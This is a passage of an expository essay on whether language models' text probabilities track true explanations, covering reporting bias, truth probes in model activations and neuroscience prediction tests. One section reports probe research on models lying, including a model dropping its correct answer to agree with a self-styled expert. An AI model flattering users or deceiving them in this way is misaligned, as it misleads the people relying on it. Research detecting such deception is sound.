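Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, replied by working out when competition can matter. It can't change the winner if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would total only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the lawn example, "it rained" and "the sprinkler ran" leave 0.72 outside the list and are only 0.08 apart, so competition could matter, and in this case it does.

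Listing the answer choices in the prompt can reduce the probability a model gives to other text. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models, all now several generations old. When the prompt labelled the choices A to D and included one worked example, nearly all the probability fell on those letters, but accuracy did not always improve. Two models trained only to predict text, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the listed answers had the least probability. Two models with further training on instructions, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, did well only when the prompt included the choices.

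A model can put all its probability on the permitted answers and still favour a wrong one, because listing the answers raises their total probability but does little to help the model choose between them. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing the choices without the question raised their share of the probability from 0 to 67 per cent on average, but accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding the question raised that share by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12.

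The correction also seems to become less useful as models improve. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it generally reduced the accuracy of their strongest models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested how well different scores separate a trained model from random guessing. The correction won 66 per cent of its comparisons with other scores for models with two billion parameters, but only 17 per cent for those with seven billion or more. They tested only three of these larger models and call the difference suggestive.

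### A correction that removes the prior

The correction has a more basic problem when used for abduction. Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed that it penalises "popular" answers, those that fit many questions. These include common causes such as rain, which is the right answer to many questions about why something is wet.

To see what the correction would do at its best, suppose that text probabilities matched the probabilities of events exactly. Dividing the probability of an explanation after the evidence by its probability before the evidence would then give, by Bayes' theorem,

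P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E)

P(E) is the same for every explanation, so the ideal correction ranks explanations by likelihood, P(E|H), regardless of their priors. The following table applies the correction to the three causes of the wet lawn and to the careful neighbour with the watering can, an explanation with a prior of one in a million and a likelihood of one.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior ÷ prior |
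|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 10.3 |
| Sprinkler | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| Burst pipe | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 8.3 |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The neighbour explanation ranks first, although its posterior probability is about one in a hundred thousand. The burst pipe scores almost as high as the sprinkler, although the sprinkler is more than a hundred times as probable.

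The correction removes the prior because the denominator mixes two reasons a text can be improbable. "Whirlpool bath" may be improbable after "the answer is" because people prefer the word "bathtub", while "a neighbour watered it at four in the morning" is improbable mostly because neighbours don't do that. The division cancels both effects, but someone looking for the truth would want to cancel only the first.

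If rival hypotheses have similar priors, ranking them by likelihood is as good as ranking them by posterior. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the correction reduced the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many right answers in that set are stock phrases, which are probable even without the question.

They say their score suits the task of choosing "the hypothesis that explains the premise", which is close to Peirce's test of whether a hypothesis would make the surprising fact a matter of course. So the correction may be useful for finding hypotheses to investigate, where the neighbour does little harm. A reasoner deciding which hypothesis to believe would have to put the prior back.

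### Message and form

Linguists face a similar problem when they use text probability to study grammar, because an odd but grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ordinary ungrammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, deal with it by dividing the probability of a string between its message, m, and whether the writer expressed that message grammatically, g:

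P(string) = Σ P(string | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

P(m) is the probability that someone sets out to express the message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they express it grammatically or ungrammatically, whichever g specifies, and P(string | m, g) is the probability that they produce this particular string. Mistakes are rare, so the probability of a grammatical sentence depends mostly on P(m). GPT-2, for example, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

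Hu and colleagues tested the framework on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. The sentences in each pair had roughly the same message, but only one was grammatical. Their log-probabilities tended to rise and fall together, as they should if both depend on a shared message. In about 80 per cent of pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. When they pooled all the English sentences, the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. With the best scoring method they tried, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one no more than 75 per cent of the time.

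Someone comparing explanations needs to keep the form of the sentences fixed, just as a linguist measuring the effect of form keeps the message fixed. "The lawn is wet because the sprinkler ran" and "The lawn is wet because the pipe burst" have the same grammar and nearly the same length, which makes them a fairer pair than a short sentence and a rambling one. The match is never perfect, because different causes need different words.

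In this framework, P(m) is the probability that someone expresses a message m. People express messages for many reasons besides their being true, so even a model that matched P(m) perfectly would not give the probability that m is true.

### Saying and truth

Let "say H" mean that the text following the prompt asserts the explanation H, in any wording. The probability of one particular string is then

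P(string | E) = P(say H | E) × P(this wording | say H, E)

In the earlier example, the second factor is 0.2 for each of the five sprinkler strings, because each has 0.10 of a total of 0.50. For "it rained" it is 1. The corrections for length and wording try to remove the second factor. The first factor still has to be related to the truth. Either H is true or it isn't, so by the law of total probability

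P(say H | E) = P(H | E) × P(say H | H, E) + P(not-H | E) × P(say H | not-H, E)

The first product covers the cases in which people say H and it is true, and the second covers the cases in which they say H and it is false. The right-hand side contains the posterior, P(H | E), but it also contains two rates that describe how often people say H when it is true and when it is false.

These habits can reverse the ranking. In an example with invented numbers, most gardens in a village have a sprinkler on a timer. People also enjoy telling an old, false story about a hidden spring that rises under the lawns on dry nights.

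| | The sprinkler ran | The hidden spring rose |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, P(H\|E) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| How often people say it if it is true | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| How often people say it if it is false | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Probability that people say it, P(say H\|E) | 0.019 | 0.104 |

For the sprinkler the calculation is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.019, and for the spring it is 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.104. The spring is therefore more than five times as probable as the sprinkler in text, even though the sprinkler is ninety times as likely to be the true explanation. A base model that had learned the village's writing perfectly would reproduce this ranking, so predicting that text better would not correct it.

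The same numbers show how weakly text probability can respond to evidence. If a is the rate at which people say H when it is true and b the rate when it is false, the formula becomes

P(say H | E) = b + (a − b) × P(H | E)

For the sprinkler, a − b is only 0.01. If new evidence raised the posterior from 0.90 to 0.99, the probability that people say so would rise from 0.0190 to 0.0199, as long as their habits stayed the same.

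### What people leave unsaid

The village example is invented, but there is good evidence that how often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this gap reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, they counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text and found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

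They explain it partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which asks speakers to be as informative as necessary but no more. People don't mention that a man has two legs, because readers will assume it. Writers also choose details partly by how interesting they are, so a report on a forest fire will list the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed. Stating one fact can also make another unnecessary. A writer who has called someone a Canadian citizen is unlikely to add that the person was born in Canada, but would probably mention a birth in Egypt. For the same reason, writers may state a cause only when it is unusual.

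Their crash figures give a rough idea of how large the differences can be. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is fewer than three mentions for each motorcycle crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash. These aren't true rates, because the web also covers other countries, other years and fiction, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

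People repeat false claims too. A program that Gordon and Van Durme used to collect general claims from text found 327 statements that the Earth goes round the Sun and 126 that the Sun goes round the Earth. The true claim was more common, but by much less than the evidence for it would justify. In an earlier evaluation of 480 claims from the same program, people rated claims it had found only once as less acceptable than those it had found two or more times, but further repetition made no difference to the ratings.

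A language model might recover what people leave unsaid, because it does more than count phrases. For example, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and a model could learn from that. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time only partly recovered such information. They gave reasonable estimates for some everyday actions that people seldom mention, such as blinking and eating. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying, and overall their estimates were further from real frequencies than simple word counts were. When a prompt described a man turning on a tap and asked for the result, versions of GPT-2 produced gushing water, but also a fire and a spray of blood.

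Colour gives a cleaner test, because researchers can ask people what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared people's answers with colours in text. On all but one measure, the text matched people's answers less well for objects that usually have a single colour than for objects that come in several. We would expect this if people mention a colour mainly when the reader couldn't guess it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested very large models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. Their results suggest that such models can overcome this kind of bias without seeing any images.

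Scale may not make up for everything that people leave out of their writing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on images with captions. People seldom write where one object is relative to another, or what is absent from a picture. In one collection of about two billion captions, only about 0.1 per cent described a spatial relation. Models did badly on questions about such things, and adding data or parameters did not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easier because they combine predictably. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, whereas scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look quite different. Causes seem more like the "before" scenes, since a model could carry over little from a running sprinkler to a burst pipe.

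Reporting bias is less of a problem for impossible events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that these are almost absent from text, so models can give them low scores, whereas unusual but possible events are often reported. The competing explanations in abduction are mostly possible events, so reporting bias remains a problem when comparing them.

### When the two rankings agree

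By the formula, an explanation with a higher posterior always has a higher text probability under three conditions. People must assert every rival at the same rate when it is true and at the same lower rate when it is false. The tested wording must make up the same share of the assertions of each rival, and the model must have learned the text accurately. For this ranking to be correct for a particular lawn, the lawns people write about must also resemble it. If people write about wet grass mainly after a pipe has burst, the posterior in the formula describes their lawns and not an ordinary one.

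Under these conditions, the text probabilities rank the explanations correctly, but their values don't match the posteriors. With a at 0.20 and b at 0.05, posteriors of 0.93 for the sprinkler and 0.06 for rain give text probabilities of 0.19 and 0.06. The sprinkler still ranks first, but it is only about three times as probable as rain instead of about fifteen times. The values would match only if people stated the explanation whenever it was true and never when it was false.

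A ranking of explanations can also stay the same when people mention some causes more readily than others. If nobody ever asserted a false explanation, the sprinkler would still rank above rain unless people were more than fifteen times as likely to mention rain when it was the cause as to mention the sprinkler when it was. The crash figures suggest that differences of that size do occur. When two explanations have similar posterior probabilities, a much smaller difference is enough to reverse their ranking.

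Some of these habits depend on the prompt. People rarely mention that a sprinkler ran on schedule, but they will if someone asks why the grass is wet, because the obvious answer is then informative. A prompt that asks for the cause should therefore reduce a base model's bias against obvious explanations, and post-training can change the probabilities further. Asking directly helps less with the hidden spring, because villagers who believe the story will repeat it when asked.

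## Whether predicting text teaches a model what is true

A base model learns to predict what people write, including what they get wrong. It might still learn which of their claims are true, if that helped it predict what they write next. Floridi and colleagues think current models have learned only the form of human explanations. The opposing view is that facts leave so many traces in text that a system could not predict text very well without inferring those facts.

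### The form of an explanation

Floridi and colleagues imagine a user who asks a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The answer lists a weak battery and then thick engine oil, and ends by calling the battery the most likely cause. On their account, the model performs neither stage of abduction, proposing explanations or choosing among them, though its answer resembles both. Its training text contains many explanations of car trouble, which often end by naming the most likely cause, so the model produces a sentence of that kind. They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

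A mechanic could test the battery, but a model without tools has nothing to check its explanation against. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models can help generate hypotheses but that people have to check them. They connect the missing check with two familiar faults: models offer an explanation even when they should say that more information is needed, and they sometimes invent a disease or a scientific study to support one.

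Floridi and colleagues reply to five objections. One is that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests, which would be surprising if they only copied the form of reasoning. Floridi and colleagues compare such a model to a student who has seen so many worked examples that a new problem in the same format is easy, but who fails when the format changes. Another objection is that abduction depends on common sense and a grasp of causes, which models lack, so the resemblance must be superficial. They concede much of this, since a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, while a model only predicts the word "fire". But they argue that people describe fire as the cause of smoke, and that learning from such sentences is often enough to imitate causal reasoning.

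A third objection is that the argument covers only models that work by predicting tokens. They answer that the leading models still work this way, including those that write hidden reasoning before they reply, because that reasoning also consists of predicted tokens. This is correct, but it leaves open what computation produces the tokens. The other two objections, from people who are even more sceptical, are that comparing a model's output to abduction treats a machine as a person, and that the output is often too incoherent to justify the comparison.

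One undisputed premise is that a model without tools can't inspect the car, which follows from its design. Whether a perfect imitation of reasoning would count as reasoning is partly a question of definition. Two other premises are empirical. The first is that models succeed on problems that resemble their training examples and fail on altered ones. Much of the evidence for this comes from tests of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Millière and Buckner report that the best models are increasingly good at competition mathematics that requires valid step-by-step proofs, but can still fail on variations of simple trick questions. The second is that models cannot discern truth, which researchers can test by looking for a difference in how a model processes true and false statements.

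### The detective's last page

Predicting text might teach a model what is true because facts help determine what people write. People mostly write that Paris is in France because it is, and a plumber's invoice mentions a burst pipe because the plumber found one. A model that inferred these facts should therefore predict the writing better.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known version of this argument in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He described a system that has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. If the system can narrow the next word down to two or three suspects, he argued, it must have understood something significant about the novel. He added that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept", whereas anyone can measure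 how well a system predicts. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made the general claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

Solving the mystery improves a model's predictions only slightly. If close reading narrows eight suspects down to two, the model saves log₂(8/2) = 2 bits on the one word that names the culprit. A novel might have 100,000 words, and learning grammar, style and the characters' habits makes most of them easier to predict. The model would therefore probably learn those things first and detection much later, if at all.

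A novel's culprit is also an odd example of a fact, because the author invented the murder, chose who did it, and planted clues so that an attentive reader could work out who it was. A system could do quite well by learning how novelists behave, for example that the first person the police arrest is seldom guilty. In a real investigation, nobody arranges the clues. The last page of the police report may also name the wrong person, and a system trained to predict that page would then need to predict the wrong name.

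Prediction therefore rewards a model for inferring whatever caused the text, and the facts are only one of the causes. When predicting text from the village that credits a hidden spring for its wet lawns, a model improves mainly by learning what the villagers believe.

### Why tracking truth could improve prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler way that predicting text could reward a model for telling true statements from false ones. It suggests that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognised the first claim as false could predict the second one better.

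Their evidence from real text is thin. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Of the events labelled certain either way, about 2.1 per cent were negative, meaning they had not happened. Two events from the same article were both negative about twice as often as chance would predict. But a strike also gets a negative label when an article correctly reports that it did not take place, so the figures may show only that denials tend to appear in the same articles.

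One test of whether the reward could work at all uses an artificial language in which each training example has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". A biased coin, which the model never sees, decides whether each example is truthful. In a truthful example both capitals are correct; otherwise the program draws both at random.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the examples are truthful and that there are 512 possible capitals. A model that had memorised every capital but ignored the first pair would give the correct second capital a probability of about 0.99 each time. A model that checked the first pair could do better. After "France, Paris" it should be almost certain of "Tokyo". After "France, Rome" it should conclude that the coin came up false and give "Tokyo" only 1/512, or about 0.002. This is a very small abduction, from an observed error to its hidden cause. When the number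 of possible capitals is very large, the average saving per example approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of truthful examples. The saving is one bit if half the examples are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the kind of network behind current language models, and worked out how it does the checking. By the time it reaches the second country, the network has added up contributions from the first pair. Simplified, the sum is

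−a₁[first country] + a₂[country whose capital the text named] + b₁[correct capital] − b₂[capital the text named]

Each bracket stands for a direction in the network's internal space, and the a's and b's are positive numbers set by training. For "France, Paris", the first two terms are both France and the last two are both Paris, so each pair largely cancels, leaving a short vector. For "France, Rome", the terms are France, Italy, Paris and Rome, so nothing cancels and the vector is longer.

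The next step, normalisation, rescales all vectors to the same length. This magnifies everything else in a short vector, including the prediction of the second capital, so the network makes that prediction with more confidence after a true pair than after a false one. Normalisation also puts true and false examples on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a weighted sum of the network's internal values can separate them.

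In a fuller version of the experiment, with 512 subjects and 99 per cent truthful examples, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. It then predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. The separation between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network stopped predicting correct answers after false pairs. This order makes sense because the network needs the memorised facts to check the first pair. When every training example was truthful, the separation never appeared.

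Small transformers went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences that were deliberately paired so that both were true or both were false. These experiments show that the reward can be sufficient, but they do not show that ordinary text supplies enough of it.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A simple classifier could separate true from false sentences with more than 95 per cent accuracy using the activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the average for true sentences, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. They don't claim that Llama uses the cancelling mechanism, and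 they call the small network a proof of concept.

In this work, "true" means only the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in the training data. If a hidden spring were the cause given in most texts about wet lawns, the spring would count as the true cause under this mechanism, and the sprinkler would count as an error.

### Looking for truth in the activations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for an internal difference between true and false statements in the Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, by adjusting the weights until true statements scored high and false ones low. They used simple claims about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers so that the results would not depend on whether the models had learned a given fact.

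Their most useful precaution was to include statements for which text probability is a bad guide to truth. The figures below are correlations between text probability and truth for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always go together, and −1 that they always go in opposite directions.

| Statements | Example | Correlation of text probability with truth |
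|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Paris is in France." | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." | −0.89 |

The model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though almost any other country would make the sentence true. Presumably the association between Paris and France outweighs the "not", and people rarely have reason to write that Paris is not in Chad.

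As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to detect probable text, using 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim. Each ended with either the token that a Llama model ranked most probable or the one it ranked hundredth. If the truth probes were also just detecting probable text, this probe should have performed as well as they did. It did well on the statements about Spanish words, where probable statements are mostly true, but worse than chance on sets where probable statements are mostly false. Truth probes generalised much better to new datasets, at least in the two larger models. Those trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on the Spanish words.

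This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model might not use it. Marks and Tegmark therefore changed the activations and watched the output. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and added the probe's direction to the activations. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With a direction taken from statements about cities, the score was 0.85 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for the largest model. When they reversed the intervention to make true statements look false, the scores were 0.97 and 0.95.

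A direction taken from the probable and improbable text also worked surprisingly well, scoring 0.70 and 0.68 for making false statements look true, though only 0.54 and 0.27 for making true statements look false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction may have worked because truth and text probability are so closely correlated for Spanish words, but they could not fully explain it. Their classification results are therefore stronger evidence than their interventions that a model encodes more than text probability.

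### Truth or something that goes with it

A probe finds whatever best separates the statements that researchers labelled true from those they labelled false, and that may not be truth. Millière and Buckner describe work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that earlier probes did worse than chance on negated versions of their training statements. Those probes may have learned to recognise something like simple, positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. Marks and Tegmark admit that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", and a probe for common belief would not help in the example of the village with the hidden spring.

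Later work partly explains the trouble with negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four small models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. In their main model, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated sentences, the same probes scored close to 0 between the fourth and tenth layers because they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and the country belong together, and only later layers seem to account for the "not".

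Other failures persisted in the later layers. To judge the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," a model has to place each city and then count. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did badly on sums with two or three. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt changed the direction that separated true from false. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the original.

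These models had between two and nine billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But the pattern is discouraging for abduction, because judging whether a sprinkler or rain wet the lawn means combining priors and likelihoods, which is more like the counting task than recalling where Paris is.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found more generality in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in Tolkien's novel although Frodo never existed. If a single direction covers both Frodo and the boiling point of water, it may mark what is stated in standard texts rather than what exists. That would fit the mechanism in the artificial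 language, where the usual attribute counts as the true one.

The probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gave up its own answer to a science question and agreed with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. Because this reversed the labels, a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 on the second set, and a probe for honesty near 1.

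Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it worked on all of them. They conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of both. This reconciles many of the earlier results, though they warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception. They also used the directions to alter the activations of a smaller model. Most of the specialised directions slightly improved its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly worsened it. The model may therefore not rely on a direction even if researchers can read it.

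Wording also affects how well probes separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on statements that they had altered by adding typing errors, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. The probes became less accurate as the statements became less like ordinary training text. The researchers had retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not just due to testing them on unfamiliar text. Accuracy also fell on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

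They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is one divided by the length-normalised text probability, so the internal signal of truth was weakest where text probability was low. This is a worry for abduction because the true explanation is sometimes strange. But they varied the wording of ordinary facts, and the signal might behave differently for a plainly worded sentence about a strange event.

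### Explaining with facts learned in training

Probes test whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, but not whether it can use what it has learned to explain something. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested this ability more directly, by asking a model to explain an observation using facts that were in its training data but not in the prompt.

Researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and always wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, they wrote 300 questions and answers that described its behaviour without showing examples of it, and they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on these descriptions. They then showed the models a conversation in which the earlier replies were all in German, for example, and asked the models to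 give their name and describe their behaviour. The name "Pangolin" did not appear in the conversation, so to produce it a model had to connect the German replies to a description from its training, and that description to the name.

GPT-4o managed this for Pangolin, giving that name more often than the other two and more often than it did before seeing any German replies. It mostly failed for Albatross and Axolotl, and vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to name Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three. The models were better at describing the behaviour they had just seen, which is easier because the examples are in the prompt. Models without the extra training never identified themselves, as expected.

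In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. The model came to behave more like Axolotl if it had first learned the descriptions of the chatbots. The descriptions evidently made the behaviour easier to learn, although the model never saw Axolotl's name and an example of the behaviour together.

Floridi and colleagues cite this work and accept that models use abductive heuristics, though only "metaphorically". The Pangolin result counts against the simplest version of their view, since the training text contained no worked example of the inference for the model to copy. The result is still modest, because German text and the word "German" are so closely associated that a model could get from one to the other without much real reasoning. The model failed on the vowel rule, which has no such obvious association.

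### Encoding the truth and expressing it

Researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a simple statement is true, but the model may still assign higher probability to a false statement than to a true one. In Llama-2-70B, for example, a probe of its activations could separate true from false negated statements about where cities are, while the model tended to assign higher probability to the false ones.

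Training rewards a base model for predicting what a writer will say, so Llama-3-8B was not malfunctioning when it lowered the probability of the correct answer after two false sentences. Lowering it is good prediction if people who have been wrong twice tend to be wrong again. A model could even use an accurate internal record of the facts to predict that someone who believes the Earth is flat will write something false.

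Millière and Buckner say that an internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. The probes provide evidence that a model's states carry information about truth, and the interventions provide some evidence that the model uses it. But a model could use this information for something other than producing true text. Millière and Buckner doubt that next-token prediction alone gives a model's states the function of representing the world. They cite an argument that post-training can give them that function when it rewards factual accuracy.

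Using a probe instead of the text probability would avoid some of these problems, but probes have been most reliable for short statements of settled fact. None of these experiments applied a probe to rival explanations of a new event. In the wet lawn example, a probe could at most recover a judgement inferred by the model, and the results on counting suggest that such judgements are harder to detect.

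## Tests of whether the more probable text is true

A direct test of whether the more probable text is true compares the probabilities a model gives to two texts that differ in a few words, one true and one false. The model isn't asked which is true. In some of these tests, this method picks the true text more often than human experts do, and in others it does worse than chance.

### Real and altered neuroscience results

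Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported one of the most favourable results in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the results in 200 of these abstracts but kept the background and methods the same. They might replace "decreases" with "increases", or swap the roles of two brain regions, and then change any later sentence that would have revealed the edit.

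For each pair, the researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity, and so the higher length-normalised text probability, as the model's choice. Most of the trouble with length and wording disappears because the two versions are nearly the same text. Let B be the shared background and methods, and R₁ and R₂ the two sets of results. Then

P(B, R₁) / P(B, R₂) = [P(B) × P(R₁ | B)] / [P(B) × P(R₂ | B)] = P(R₁ | B) / P(R₂ | B)

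P(B) cancels, so an oddly written introduction doesn't matter. The test then compares how probable each set of results is given those methods. With perplexity, the cancellation is exact only if both versions have the same number of tokens, but small edits keep the token counts close.

The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Each beat the 171 human experts, who averaged 63.4 per cent. Counting only the answers of people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human figure to 66.2 per cent. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than versions with extra training for conversation.

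The models' scores depended on the description of the study as well as on the altered sentences. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers supplied only the sentences containing the results, and it also fell when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield.

The models might have memorised the real abstracts. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program, zlib, could shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but has a low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. The check isn't very sensitive, though. For some models the researchers knew the training data, and papers in it had much the same ratios of the two measures as papers outside it, so they can't tell from the ratio whether a model has seen a particular abstract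 once. They suspect that models store scientific papers as general patterns. A small model that they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts, also beat the experts, which is better evidence against memorisation.

The text may still contain hints, because scientists write an abstract after they know the results, and its background may favor what they found. However, the experts had the same hints and did worse.

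A later experiment makes the models' success look less like a scientist's reasoning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 small GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Some processed the text forwards, some backwards and some in a scrambled order. In theory the order makes no difference to the probability of the whole text, since

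P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) = P(w₂) × P(w₁ | w₂)

In practice the scrambled models predicted text much less well, while the forward and backward models performed similarly. Both matched or beat the experts on BrainBench, with no significant difference between them. An earlier paper, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), had also found that backward models excelled, but that their judgements agreed less with experts' judgements. This difference disappeared once Luo, Xu and colleagues corrected errors in the set-up. A backward model processes the conclusions before the methods, so it can't be working forwards from a study's design to its outcome. The score seems to measure how well the results and methods fit together, judged against earlier papers.

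Models and experts also tended to fail on different items. In the original study, the correlation between item difficulty for a model and for people was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. This difference is useful when combining human and model judgments, as *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does.

More recent forecasting tests with newer models have had mixed results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs of research ideas and connected it to a program that retrieves papers. The system then predicted which of two new ideas would perform better in experiments. On pairs of language-processing ideas published after the model's training data ended, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time, well above human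 experts. *SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments across the natural sciences. Models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and experts about 20 per cent, which the researchers consider far too low to guide experiments. SciPredict's figures aren't comparable with those from BrainBench, where guessing alone gives 50 per cent, and neither of the newer tests simply compares text probabilities.

BrainBench counts an answer as correct if it matches the result a paper reported, and some published results are wrong. The task is also to predict an outcome from a method, whereas abduction starts from the outcome and looks for a cause, so BrainBench is closer to a test of the likelihood, P(E|H), than of the posterior.

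### Possible, typical and related

Sentences about everyday events make it easier to see what raises or lowers text probability. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", each with a probable ending ("ice"), an improbable one ("snow"), an impossible one ("fire") and an inconceivable one ("yesterday"). Three GPT-2 models and two Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, all gave the probable endings the highest average probability, followed by the improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones.

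Word frequency can't explain this, because the words in the inconceivable endings were the most common. A program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens also couldn't separate the four kinds. The models had evidently learned something more general than which words occur together. The distinction between improbable and impossible events matters most when someone is ruling out explanations, and it was the last one that another model, OLMo 7B, learned during training.

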